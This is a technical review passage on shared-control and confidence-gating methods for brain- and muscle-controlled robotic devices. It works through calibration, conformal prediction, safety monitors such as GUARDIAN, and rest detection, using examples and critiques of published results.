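Blending has also worked with scalp recordings. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tested ten healthy people who steered an arm with their eyes and set its speed by imagining a push. None of the 200 trials with help on direction ended in a collision, compared with about a third of the 200 trials without it. This setting was easier because the users had already selected the target and the system knew where the obstacles were, so the copilot didn't have to infer either. The test also shows little about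 misread directions, since the EEG signal affected only speed.

The copilot always proposes the maximum speed, 1.8 centimetres per second, and its share of control grows near the target. A worrying side effect is that when the user and the copilot have equal shares, the arm keeps moving at half that speed even if the decoder correctly detects that the user is resting.

### Weighing two kinds of uncertainty

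Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, calculate the weight from both the copilot's uncertainty and the noise in the command. A neural network looks at the movement so far, the possible goals and the obstacles, and predicts several manoeuvres that the user might intend. For each one, the controller combines the predicted movement with the current command. In one dimension, the copilot's share is

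γ = command variance / (command variance + prediction variance)

where the command variance measures how noisy the interface is, and the prediction variance measures how unsure the network is. If they are 1 and 4, the copilot gets 20% of the control. If the interface becomes much noisier and its variance rises to 16, the copilot gets 80%, even though its prediction is no better than before.

The controller also favours manoeuvres that match the command, so it can pass a pillar on whichever side the user chooses. It then searches for a collision-free path. In the live brain-control tests, it took over completely for 150 milliseconds whenever a command was about to cause a crash.

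Two monkeys with implanted electrodes used the system to steer a virtual robot around an obstacle to a target. Across 1,976 trials, they succeeded 71.5% of the time with assistance and 42.0% without it. In a second test, the obstacle appeared partway through the movement. Over 1,058 trials, one monkey succeeded 79.4% of the time with assistance and 57.1% without it.

In a third test, the target jumped to a new position when the robot was about halfway there, and the same monkey had to change course. This time assistance lowered the success rate, from 79.7% to 67.4% over 1,786 trials. By the time the monkey turned, the controller's confidence in the old target was often high enough to override the new commands. A command that contradicts the prediction may be noise or a change of mind, a problem Song and colleagues call the "action–noise dilemma."

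These live tests are large, but they don't show that goal inference caused the benefit. Both tests that showed a benefit had an obstacle in the way, and the unassisted monkeys often got stuck against it. A simple system that steered around obstacles without inferring goals might have produced much of the gain, but Song and colleagues didn't test one with the monkeys.

They did run a related comparison in which 26 people used a keyboard. Success was 94.6% with no assistance, 97.3% with their controller and 94.2% with a baseline that used hindsight optimization. Only one participant preferred the baseline, and some found it too aggressive. These results are weak evidence about Javdani and colleagues' method, because the baseline used hindsight optimization only to estimate the goal. It then added to the user's command a pull towards the possible goals and a push away from obstacles, instead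 of planning the way the original does.

Song and colleagues' controller had no collisions in the keyboard test, but 2.7% of trials ended without reaching the goal. In some of these trials, the controller blocked the route the user wanted to take, and in others it trapped the robot near the wrong goal.

### Letting the goal belief set the weight

BRACE (Bayesian Reinforcement Assistance with Context Encoding) learns its weight by trial and error. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (January 2026), Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues give a neural network the full list of goal probabilities, along with the state of the device and the surroundings. The network outputs γ, the weight used in the linear blend.

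The part that infers the goal first learns from 1,968 cursor movements with known goals. Both parts then train together, so that goal estimates that lead to bad assistance are corrected even if they were statistically accurate. In one test, the success rate was 81.5% when the goal inference stayed fixed after the first stage, compared with 94.9% for the best jointly trained version. The fixed version took 4.13 seconds per task, compared with 3.96 seconds for a version that received no information about the goal, so a separately trained estimate may have been no better than none.

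Farhadi and colleagues prove two theorems about the best γ. The first is that the best γ falls as the goal becomes more uncertain and rises as the surroundings become more constrained, for example near obstacles. The proof assumes that performance varies smoothly with γ and has a single peak nearby. It also assumes that assistance becomes more valuable as constraints tighten, which is already close to the claim that the best γ rises with constraint.

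The proof of the first half assumes that the belief gradually concentrates on the true goal, and that extra help is worth more for that goal than for the average one. It therefore doesn't cover a belief that concentrates on the wrong goal, which a run of misread commands can produce.

The second theorem compares using the whole belief with using only the most probable goal. Suppose the best γ is 0.8 for the glass and 0.4 for the kettle, and the belief is 60–40 in favour of the glass. A copilot that considers only the glass chooses 0.8. One that considers both goals chooses 0.64, if errors in γ matter equally for each. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the best γ, so choosing 0.64 reduces the expected loss by 40%. If the best γ were the same for both goals, considering both would give no advantage.

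The theorem is sound but close to true by definition, because a weight chosen to maximise expected performance can't have a lower expected performance than any other weight. It also assumes that the belief is correct. Farhadi and colleagues cite the theorem in support of joint training, but the proof doesn't involve joint training. The evidence for joint training comes from the experiments.

In the main experiment, 12 people moved a cursor with a game controller:

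| Control method | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| User sets γ by hand | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| Copilot that steps in only when it rates its own action higher | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

BRACE's γ averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. Farhadi and colleagues present this as confirming the first theorem, but their training reward penalises assistance far from a target, so some of the pattern comes from the reward.

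BRACE also did best in two simulations. In the first, a robot arm had to put a cube into the correct one of three similar bins. It succeeded 86% of the time with BRACE and 68% with the copilot that steps in selectively. In the second, strong random noise disturbed a simulated user's commands. The simulated user reached 4.8 targets per minute with BRACE and 2.4 alone.

None of this tests misclassified commands. Farhadi and colleagues modelled EEG noise from 798 cursor movements by people using a brain-computer interface, but their model only adds jitter to a smooth path towards the correct goal. The jitter is typically 3.2% of the path length, or 1.3 centimetres on a 40-centimetre reach, and its correlation halves at every step, so deviations soon cancel out. The model doesn't cover a decoder that outputs "right" for two seconds while the user wants the glass.

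*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler rule that needs no training. The user's weight equals the entropy of the belief over the possible goals, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With six goals, a belief of 50% in one and 10% in each of the others gives the user a weight of 0.84. At 90% in one and 2% in each of the others, the weight drops to 0.27.

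The controller plans ten steps ahead, looking for movements that avoid obstacles and stay close to the user's commanded position and the probable goals, in proportion to those weights. Because it applies the obstacle limits to the combined movement, it can reject the straight path into the pillar that a plain average would take.

Twenty people used the new system to pick items out of a bin with a game controller while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They took 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds for two controllers that based assistance on distance. Participants felt about equally in control with the new system and the faster of the other two. Only the new system used gaze, and Genua and colleagues haven't yet tested how much of the gain came from using it. The experiment didn't involve brain signals.

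### Who should lead when the signal is poor

BRACE and the entropy rule both give control back to the user when the goal is unclear. This makes sense with a game controller, since the user knows the goal and the controller transmits their commands accurately. But with a bad decoder, the goal is often unclear because the commands are unreliable, and these rules then give those commands more weight.

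Other designs shift control toward the autonomous policy. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) recommends giving little weight to a user who can't be trusted to make the right decisions. Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, feed the operator's command into the autonomous policy, and only the policy's output reaches the machine. The policy also receives an estimate of the operator's skill, based on how much the operator's past actions differed from a reference agent's. In a case study of a tree-harvesting machine, they report that the policy copes particularly well with a noisy, uncooperative operator.

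A small calculation shows why the two camps disagree. Suppose the correct movement is one unit to the left or right, so holding still is always one unit off. The command is noisy but right on average. The copilot moves one full unit towards the goal it considers more probable, so it is either right or two units off. If their errors are independent, the average squared error is lowest when the copilot's weight γ is N/(N + G), where N is the command's average squared error and G is the copilot's.

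| Command | Chance that the copilot has the right goal | Best γ | Error with best γ | Error if the device holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (N = 0.3) | 95% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Clean (N = 0.3) | 50% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Noisy (N = 4.8) | 95% | 0.96 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Noisy (N = 4.8) | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |

At either noise level, the best γ falls as the goal becomes less certain, as in BRACE's theorem. But for a given goal certainty, the best γ rises as the command becomes noisier. The theorem holds command quality fixed, so it does not imply that a bad decoder should be trusted more. In the last row, the best blend gives the copilot most of the control and is still worse than not moving.

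Blending works less well in practice than in the table, because the copilot's belief about the user's goal comes largely from the same commands. If a slipped electrode makes the decoder output "right" repeatedly, the copilot will also wrongly identify the kettle as the user's goal. The command and the copilot's action are then wrong for the same reason, so no value of γ can correct the blended action.

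A copilot also can't distinguish an ambiguous goal from an unreliable decoder using the goal probabilities alone. If both objects are straight ahead and the decoder reliably outputs "forward", the belief stays at 50–50, but the arm should still follow the commands. Five "left" commands and five "right" commands also leave the belief at 50–50, but following them would make the arm wobble. The copilot needs a separate measure of the decoder's reliability, such as a recent confusion matrix. Song and colleagues' formula has a term for decoder reliability, but they treat the noise as a constant that designers estimate or set by hand, so the formula wouldn't respond to a decoder that gets worse during the day.

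Giving the copilot more control is easiest to justify when it can work out the right action without the user. It can largely do this in tree harvesting, where a reference agent can calculate a good order in which to cut the trees, and it can also do this when steering around a pillar. But when the user is choosing between water and tea, a copilot that takes over from a noisy decoder can only guess which one the user wants, even if it moves more smoothly.

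When both the command and the goal are uncertain, the device can stop and wait. BRACE has no separate option for this, since its formula always divides the movement between the two inputs. Stopping delays the task and isn't always safe, for example when a wheelchair is halfway across a road. If the first part of the path to each possible goal is the same, as in the example with both objects ahead, the copilot can move along that part while it collects more commands.

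The copilot can also ask the user which object they want, but the answer has to pass through a decoder too. If the decoder reads "yes" and "no" correctly 70% of the time, one answer provides as much evidence as one more "left" or "right". A question is more useful if the answer comes through a clearer signal. For example, the system could show a flickering light beside each object and detect which one the user is watching. This works for many people who can't control a device through imagined movement.

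## Confidence gates: acting only when the decoder is sure enough

A confidence gate lets a command through only if the decoder's confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise the device holds, executing no new command until one reaches the threshold. *Big data in myoelectric control*, which covers gesture recognition from muscle signals, gives the usual reasoning that doing nothing is better than doing the wrong thing. The threshold should depend on how much better doing nothing is in a given situation.

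### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong movement costs the user 10 units (of time, annoyance or risk), waiting costs 1, and a correct movement costs nothing. If a command has probability p of being correct, acting on it has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p). That is less than 1 only if p is above 0.9, so the gate should open at 90% confidence. In general:

act if p > 1 − (cost of waiting / cost of a wrong action)

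If a mistaken "grasp" command only closes the gripper on empty air and has a penalty of 2, the threshold drops to 50%. If a mistaken "right" command swings the arm into a boiling kettle and has a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to 99%. Using a single threshold for every command is therefore a compromise.

*Long-Term Brain–Computer Interface Functional Electrical Stimulation Enhances Neuroplasticity and Functional Recovery* describes a stroke therapy that stimulates the patient's muscles when the decoder's output for imagined movement passes a threshold. The threshold started at 70% of the maximum output and could move between 55% and 85%. Each week the therapists raised it by 5% if accuracy had exceeded 75% for two sessions, and lowered it by 5% if accuracy had fallen below 60%. Patients with less accurate decoders therefore got lower thresholds. That may be sensible in therapy, where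 a badly timed stimulation probably does less harm than discouraging the patient, but a robot arm would need a higher threshold when its decoder is less accurate.

Confidence gates also cause longer delays when commands are slow to produce. In *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation* (2025), users took an average of 4.7 seconds to produce one command by imagining a movement. If a gate on such a system let through one in four attempts, and the attempts were independent, each action would take about 19 seconds on average.

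### When 95% confidence means 75% accuracy

In *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control*, Shinde, Shete and Mehendale (2026) credit Chow with working out the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the true probabilities are known. A decoder only estimates those probabilities, and its estimates are often too high.

Take an overconfident decoder that outputs 100 commands. It gives 60 of them 95% confidence, but only 45 of those (75%) are correct. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 70%, and 22 of those (55%) are correct. The standard measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs:

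ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18. A gate at 90% lets through the 60 high-confidence commands. The designer expects three errors among them, but 15 occur. With the penalties above, 10 per error and 1 per hold, the 15 errors add 150 and the 40 holds add 40, for a total of 190. Holding on all 100 commands would have given a total penalty of 100, so the gate leaves the user worse off than a device that never moves.

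Recalibration would relabel the 95% outputs as 75%, so the gate would never open. Keeping it shut is correct given those penalties for errors, but it makes the device useless, because calibration corrects the confidence figures without making the decoder more accurate.

A low ECE isn't enough for a good gate, which also needs correct outputs to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A decoder with 40% accuracy that gives every output 40% confidence has an ECE of zero, but a threshold can only pass all of its commands or none. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* examined systems that combine a neural decoder with a language model that fills in where the decoder is uncertain, and found that their confidence does not reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. Artificially altering the probabilities, while leaving the most probable answer unchanged,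 improved performance substantially. This shows how much better probabilities could help, but not how to get them, because the "oracle" alterations used knowledge that a working system lacks.

### A calibrated gate for unsteady arms

Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, designed a gate for a wearable device that steadies the arms of people with tremor or poor coordination. The device should support a deliberate reach and ignore an involuntary shake. A neural network uses two seconds of gaze, hand and scene data to predict which of 21 kinds of action, such as "cut" or "pour", will start half a second later.

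On recordings of 32 people in a kitchen, the network was right 40% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40, so its average confidence was roughly 80%. Two simple corrections lowered the ECE with little change in accuracy. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities flatter. It cut the ECE to 0.07. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve from the network's confidence to its observed accuracy, and cut the ECE to 0.04.

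Gaus and colleagues then derive a guarantee that at least a fraction τ − ε of the executed actions will be correct if calibration is off by at most ε for commands above the threshold τ. A threshold of 0.90 and an ε of 0.04 would give 86%. But the measured 0.04 is an average over all outputs. If only a tenth of them pass the gate, the error among those could be as high as 0.40. A designer who wants to use the guarantee therefore has to measure ε for the commands above the threshold.

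In a replay of the recordings with a threshold of 0.5, 62% of the actions were correct without calibration and 80% with it. The paper reports this as a 47% relative improvement, but it is 29%. Much of the gain came from acting less often. Isotonic regression can't change which outputs rank highest, and temperature scaling changes the ranking only a little, so a stricter threshold on the uncalibrated scores should do nearly as well. The main benefit of calibration is that the designer can calculate the threshold from the relative harm of wrong and missed actions instead of finding it by trial and error.

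The most cautious setting Gaus and colleagues describe acts about 25% of the time and is right in about 80% of those cases. By the cost formula, acting at that accuracy is worthwhile only if a wrong action does less than five times as much harm as waiting. They argue that waiting does little harm with their device because it follows the user's own movement during a hold, but a paralysed person who controls an arm by EEG has no movement to follow.

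The evidence is preliminary because no one wore the device, the recorded movements were smoother than those of the intended users, and the researchers fitted the calibration to the same validation recordings they later replayed.

### GUARDIAN: more checks on the same command

If confidence is unreliable, a gate can check other things as well. GUARDIAN, which Kim and Parker Jones present in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, monitors a decoder with four commands for a robot arm: "grasp" (imagined left hand), "release" (right hand), "move to" (feet) and "rotate" (tongue). It processes each output in five steps:

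1. It mixes the decoder's probabilities with a uniform distribution, using the formula αp + (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.8, a confidence of 90% becomes 77%.
2. It calculates the entropy of the result, scaled from 0 (certain) to 1 (no idea), and halts at 0.75 or above. With α = 0.8, an output needs about 75% confidence to pass if the rest of the probability is spread evenly.
3. It measures signal strength between 20 and 45 cycles per second, where muscle activity shows up, and halts if the average across electrodes is 2.5 standard deviations above the user's baseline.
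4. It looks at the last ten outputs and halts if the most probable command changed in at least three of the nine steps between them.
5. It turns the command into a goal and a plan, and halts if an object is out of reach, the arm's configuration is unsafe or a transition is invalid.

A single failed check keeps the arm where it is.

Some of these checks are weaker than they look. The mixing applies the same formula to every output of a given decoder, so it works like a stricter entropy limit and adds no information about which outputs are right. Averaging over electrodes can hide a local artifact. If a clenched jaw pushes three of 22 electrodes ten standard deviations above baseline, the average rises by only 1.4. The decoder also has no "rest" output, so when the user is resting, only a halt can prevent a false activation.

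Kim and Parker Jones tested GUARDIAN on existing EEG recordings of 5,184 trials from nine healthy people over two days. They trained four decoders, whose accuracy fell from 51–59% on validation data to 27–46% on test data. Guessing would give 25%. The monitor halted 52–71% of trials, and its "safety rate" was 94–97%.

### What a 97% safety rate measures

The safety rate is the share of trials in which the monitor made the right decision, either halting a wrong command or allowing a correct one. A monitor that halted everything would be right whenever the decoder was wrong, so the worse the decoder, the higher the score for doing nothing. The last three columns below are all safety rates:

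| Decoder | Test accuracy | Always halting | Confidence check only | Full GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 46% | 54% | 78% | 94% |
| Riemannian | 30% | 70% | 71% | 96% |
| Light CNN | 28% | 72% | 74% | 96% |
| RealIntent | 27% | 73% | 74% | 97% |

For three of the four decoders, a confidence check gives a safety rate one or two percentage points higher than switching the arm off. The safety rate can also rise as decoding gets worse. Over 50 minutes of testing, EEGNet's accuracy dropped from 48% to 43%, while the safety rate rose from 93.8% to 95.2% because the monitor halted more often. *A Study on Rejecting Non-Target and Misclassified Motions* makes a similar point about prosthetic hands, where high rejection rates reflected overly cautious criteria and did not show that a method was better at telling motions apart.

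GUARDIAN's accuracy, halt rate and safety rate together imply that 8–10% of the commands it executed were wrong, even though its safety rate was 97%. Kim and Parker Jones attribute 42% of the monitor's failures to misclassifications made with high confidence.

Still, the full system appears to do far better than always halting, but that result is hard to believe. For RealIntent, the figures imply that out of 100 trials, GUARDIAN allowed about 26 of the 27 correct commands and blocked about 71 of the 73 wrong ones. It would need a very good way of telling them apart, and the appendix shows that confidence wasn't one. Even in the highest confidence bin, only 26–51% of outputs were correct, depending on the decoder. Entropy comes from the same probabilities, so it can't do much better.

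The ablations removed one component at a time. The safety rate was still 85–87% without the entropy check, and it was 82–89% without the mixing step, 92–93% without the artifact check, 93–95% without the oscillation check and 91–93% without the logical checks. A monitor for RealIntent can reach 85% only by halting at least 58% of trials, yet in the full system artifacts caused at most 11% of interventions, oscillations at most 6% and logical violations even fewer. These numbers are consistent only if most of the trials that failed the entropy check also failed another check. The recordings contain no robot or objects, so the logical checks must have run on an assumed scene.

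The stated settings don't match the results either. At the Riemannian decoder's α of 0.5, even an output with 100% confidence has an entropy of 0.77 after mixing. That is over the limit, so the monitor should have halted every trial, but the paper reports that it halted 68%. Light CNN and RealIntent used an α of 0.6, at which an output needs about 90% confidence to pass. Only 13–15% of their outputs were that confident, but the monitor executed about 29%.

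A separate noise test raises a similar doubt. The safety rate was 36.5% on clean signals, far below the headline 94–97%, but 98.1% on noisy ones. If noise reduces a four-command decoder to guessing, its outputs are correct only by chance, and no monitor can tell which ones are right. Halting every command would then give the best possible safety rate, about 75%, well below the reported 98.1%.

The paper supports the claims that weak EEG decoders can be badly overconfident, that a confidence threshold barely helps them, and that checks like these take less than a millisecond. But it is not good evidence that GUARDIAN makes a decoder with 27% accuracy safe to connect to an arm.

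### Gates that filter muscle signals and hand paths

Shinde and colleagues give a more believable estimate of what a gate can do. They used muscle sensors on the forearm to record three hand gestures from 13 healthy adults. The classifier was 80% accurate on people it had not been trained on, and recalibration cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.147 to 0.038. The system rejected windows with low confidence and then took a majority vote over successive windows.

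| | Classifier alone | With gate and voting |
|---|---|---|
| False actuation | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| Windows rejected | 0% | 18.4% |
| Median delay | 0.60 s | 1.95 s |

This is a large reduction in errors, but the delay more than tripled, even for correct commands. The gate also can't remove the 7.4% of windows in which the classifier was confidently wrong, and voting can correct those errors only if they are brief. These results come from muscle signals in healthy arms, which are much easier to decode than EEG.

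A gate can also filter a continuous path. Li, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Copilot-Assisted Second-Thought Framework for Brain-to-Robot Hand Motion Decoding*, decoded the positions of the thumb and index finger from EEG while people reached for an object, lifted it and put it back. A second network estimated which phase of the movement the person was in, and a third, the critic, assigned a confidence to each decoded point. The filter dropped points whose confidence fell below a threshold, which depended on the phase and was higher for points whose phase looked wrong.

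For the participant whose results are shown, the correlation between the decoded and real paths rose from 0.87 to 0.93 after the filter dropped fewer than 20% of the points, and most of the sudden reversals in the decoded path disappeared. With a stricter filter that kept only 28% of the points, the results became erratic.

Li, Wang and Liu acknowledge that the filter can only remove unreliable points, not correct them. The arm still has to do something during the gaps, and the higher correlation applies only to the remaining points. Correlation also ignores constant offsets, so a path could score 0.93 while running several centimetres to one side of the glass. The participants made real movements and the arm was simulated, so the test provides little evidence about how a paralysed user would manage while trying to compensate for their own errors.

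### Falling back on other sensors

When a command fails the gate, the device may have a better option than holding. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that work alongside people and already make predictions about them from other sensors. The system makes a second prediction that includes EEG and uses it only when it estimates that the EEG will help. Otherwise, it uses the original prediction.

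They argue that confidence alone can't settle this, because a confident EEG prediction is worthless if the original was already right. Instead, a small network estimates the probability q that adding EEG will help, the likely improvement if it does and the likely damage if it doesn't. The expected gain is

q × improvement − (1 − q) × damage

If using the EEG has a 70% chance of reducing the error by 0.05 and a 30% chance of increasing it by 0.20, the expected gain is −0.025, so the system ignores the EEG even though it would probably have helped.

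On three datasets, the estimated gains correlated with the real ones at 0.35–0.61, so the network has learned something about when to trust EEG, but its estimates are rough. The approach needs a usable prediction without EEG. A camera can help predict whether a worker has noticed a hazard, for example by tracking their gaze, but not whether a user wants water or tea.

### Conformal gates and their guarantees

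Conformal prediction replaces the single most probable command with a set of plausible ones, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) describes the usual method. The designer collects recordings with known labels and gives each a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. For a 90% guarantee, the cut-off for including a label in the set is roughly the score that 90% of the recordings fall below.

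If the cut-off is 0.65, each set contains every command with a probability of at least 35%. If the decoder gives "left" 80%, the set contains only "left" and the device acts. If it gives "left" 50% and "right" 40%, the set contains both and the device holds.

The method works with any decoder, however badly calibrated, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning roughly that new commands come from the same source as the calibration recordings, in no particular order. A cap that slips or a user who tires during the day breaks this assumption.

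The 90% is also an average over all commands. *ConformalHDC* (2026), which applies the method to neural decoding, distinguishes this average guarantee from a stronger one that holds for each label separately. The difference matters for rare commands. If "stop" makes up 5% of commands, the sets could miss it 60% of the time and still reach 90% overall if they include the other commands about 93% of the time.

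A bigger problem for a gate is that the guarantee covers the sets, not the actions. In a medical study, *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the sets contained the true outcome close to 90% of the time, as intended. But 72.7% of them contained both possible outcomes and so could not be wrong. All the misses, about 10% of cases, must have come from the 27.3% of sets with a single outcome. A device that acted whenever the set had one member would therefore have been wrong roughly 37% of the times it acted, even though the 90% guarantee held.

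In *MyoGestic*, Sîmpetru, Braun and colleagues (2025) tried a conformal filter on muscle signals from people with spinal cord injuries or amputations, who attempted hand movements shown on a screen. When the filter's set of possible movements contained more than one, the software chose the movement that had appeared most often in recent sets. According to the 2024 preprint, the software looked back over the last 75 sets, and the researchers ran the filter on the recordings after the sessions.

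| Participant | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal injury 1 | 79.4% | 88.3% |
| Spinal injury 2 | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| Spinal injury 3 | 75.8% | 56.4% |
| Amputation 1 | 58.5% | 52.2% |
| Amputation 2 | 73.5% | 74.2% |

Three of the five people did better with the filter and two did worse, and the average fell from 74% to 71%. That is too few people to settle whether the filter helps, but designers should test it on each user before switching it on.

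*Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) uses another version, which does not assume exchangeability. Its system turns two-dimensional input, such as from a joystick, into movements of a seven-jointed arm, and predicts a range for the intended movement. The system widens later ranges each time a range misses the intended movement and narrows them slightly each time a range contains it. In a cup-grasping task, the uncorrected ranges contained the intended movement 53% of the time and the adaptive ones 93%, against a target of 90%.

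The miss rate is certain to approach the target over a long enough run, whatever the data look like. With Zhao and colleagues' settings, the miss rate after T steps is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target. This guarantees nothing for the first 181 steps, and guaranteeing a miss rate within five percentage points of the target takes about 3,600 steps, or six minutes at ten steps per second. The misses could also all come in a row without violating the guarantee.

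The method also requires the user's true intended movement after every step. Zhao and colleagues got this from recorded demonstrations, but a person controlling an arm by EEG can't supply it, because a system that could read their intention that well wouldn't need the gate. Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping the robot when the range gets too wide. They showed that wide ranges go with larger errors, but they didn't test whether stopping the robot helps.

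### When holding is the dangerous choice

All of these gates treat holding as the safe option. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) points out that some adaptive conformal methods assume that a cautious fallback always exists. A wheelchair halfway across a road may not have one. If a command takes 4.7 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels another 65 metres while the user repeats a rejected "forward".

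The penalty formula can handle this if the penalty for waiting is allowed to change. On the pavement, where the penalty is 1 for waiting and 10 for a wrong move, the wheelchair should act above 90% confidence. In the road, the penalty for waiting might rise to 8, which lowers the threshold to 20%. If waiting is as bad as the worst wrong move, the chair should act on its best guess. The decoder can't distinguish these situations, so the system has to use cameras or a map to set the threshold.

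A gate may also block action when the user most needs it. A user who sees a car coming is likely to tense up, which adds muscle artifacts to the EEG. GUARDIAN's artifact check would then trigger a halt.

Commands to stop need a lower confidence threshold than commands to move. Suppose a missed stop is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary one. The agent should then stop whenever the probability that the user wants to stop exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A gate that requires 90% confidence for every command would ignore most of those stops.

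The device's behavior during a hold also matters, because an arm carrying a glass has to keep gripping it, but a hand that has closed on something hot has to let go. Sîmpetru and colleagues note that their filter helps prevent the hand from opening by accident during a grasp but may also delay an opening the user wants.

When the decoder is unsure, slowing a movement is sometimes better than stopping it. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* trains a classifier to distinguish brain activity during good cursor control from activity during bad control, so that software can damp a doubtful movement without blocking it. A wheelchair crossing a road could instead continue to the far kerb at a steady speed and wait there, as long as its own sensors show that the way is clear.

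If an electrode comes loose, the decoder's confidence may stay low, keeping the gate closed until someone fixes the electrode. A user who can't speak or move can't explain what is wrong, so if the gate stays closed too long, the device needs to treat this as a fault and call a carer without waiting for a command.

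## Telling a command from rest

A decoder that chooses only between "left" and "right" assigns them probabilities that add up to 100%, even while the user is watching television. Its confidence is how likely a command is if the user is giving one. It doesn't estimate whether the user is giving a command, and for most of the day the user isn't. A confidence gate can therefore let a command through when the user intends none.

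### Why confidence doesn't detect rest

Suppose the decoder is 95% confident in "left" over "right", but the signal has only a 10% chance of coming from a deliberate attempt. The probability that the user wants "left" is then 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%.

*On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations* (Eddy, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) tested whether low confidence identifies unintended signals. Twenty people wore a muscle-sensing armband while they wrote, typed, used a phone, walked and drove in a simulator. The classifier could output one of four hand gestures or "no movement". In most of these activities, it output a gesture more than half the time, because picking up a pen, for example, uses much the same muscles as a command to close the hand. Rejecting the low-confidence outputs worked only slightly better than rejecting outputs at random.

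Adding "rest" as one more class helps, but rest isn't a single pattern. Bashashati, Ward and Birch (2007), in *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface*, call it the "no-control" state, in which a user may be daydreaming or thinking about lunch. Their EEG system used two detectors in series. The first detected whether the person was moving a hand, and if so, the second identified which hand. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the better version of this design detected 58% of the real hand movements of four able-bodied people.

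At 16 decisions per second, a 1% false activation rate means one false activation about every six seconds, and Bashashati and colleagues considered it too high for most practical uses. The 58% also slightly overstates performance, because a movement counted as detected if any of the 12 or so decisions around it was positive. With a 1% chance of a false activation per decision, up to 11% of movements would count as detected by chance alone.

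These rates matter because people leave their devices on. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man who used an implanted speech and cursor interface at home for an average of 9.5 hours a day. If a robot arm were on for that long and its user rested 90% of the time, it would have to stay still for more than eight hours a day.

Newer rest detectors still make many errors on individual windows of signal. In *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put a rest detector in front of the command classifier and reached about 80% accuracy on two sets of EEG recordings. The detector judges eight windows per second, so if it let through a fifth of the rest windows, it would cause 1.6 false alarms per second.

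Their system also handles a third case, in which the user's mind is active but not on any command, for example during inner speech or a reaction to a loud noise. In the tests, imagined left- and right-hand movements served as commands, and imagined foot and tongue movements served as stray thoughts. Given one signal window of each kind, ordinary confidence identified the stray one about 50% of the time in the larger dataset, which is no better than chance. A new score did so 70% of the time. It adds two measurements: how far the signal lies from the training examples, and how abruptly it changes from one window to the next. However, imagined foot and tongue movements are more uniform than everyday stray thoughts, and Liu and colleagues tested the system only on replayed recordings.

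### Dwell, hysteresis and cooldown

A single window is too unreliable to start a robot, so designers add rules about timing:

- Dwell requires the evidence to last for a set number of windows.
- Hysteresis uses a high threshold for starting and a lower one for stopping, so that a score hovering around one value doesn't make the device stutter.
- Cooldown is a period after an action when the system ignores new commands. *Asynchronous BCI control using high-frequency SSVEP* mentions earlier robot-arm systems that used such a pause, under the name "refractory time", because the arm needs time to finish each movement.

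Suppose a score for "the user wants to move" arrives every quarter of a second. The arm starts after three scores in a row above 0.7 and stops when the score falls below 0.4. After stopping, it ignores the next four scores.

| Time (s) | Score | Arm | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | holds | low score |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | holds | one high score out of three |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | holds | count returns to zero |
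| 1.00 | 0.75 | holds | one out of three |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | holds | two out of three |
| 1.50 | 0.90 | starts | three out of three |
| 1.75 | 0.60 | moves | still above 0.4 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | moves | still above 0.4 |
| 2.25 | 0.35 | stops | below 0.4, cooldown begins |
| 2.50 | 0.80 | holds | cooldown |
| 2.75 | 0.85 | holds | cooldown |
| 3.00 | 0.90 | holds | cooldown |
| 3.25 | 0.30 | holds | cooldown ends |

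With a single threshold of 0.7 and no other rules, the arm would have started three times instead of once.

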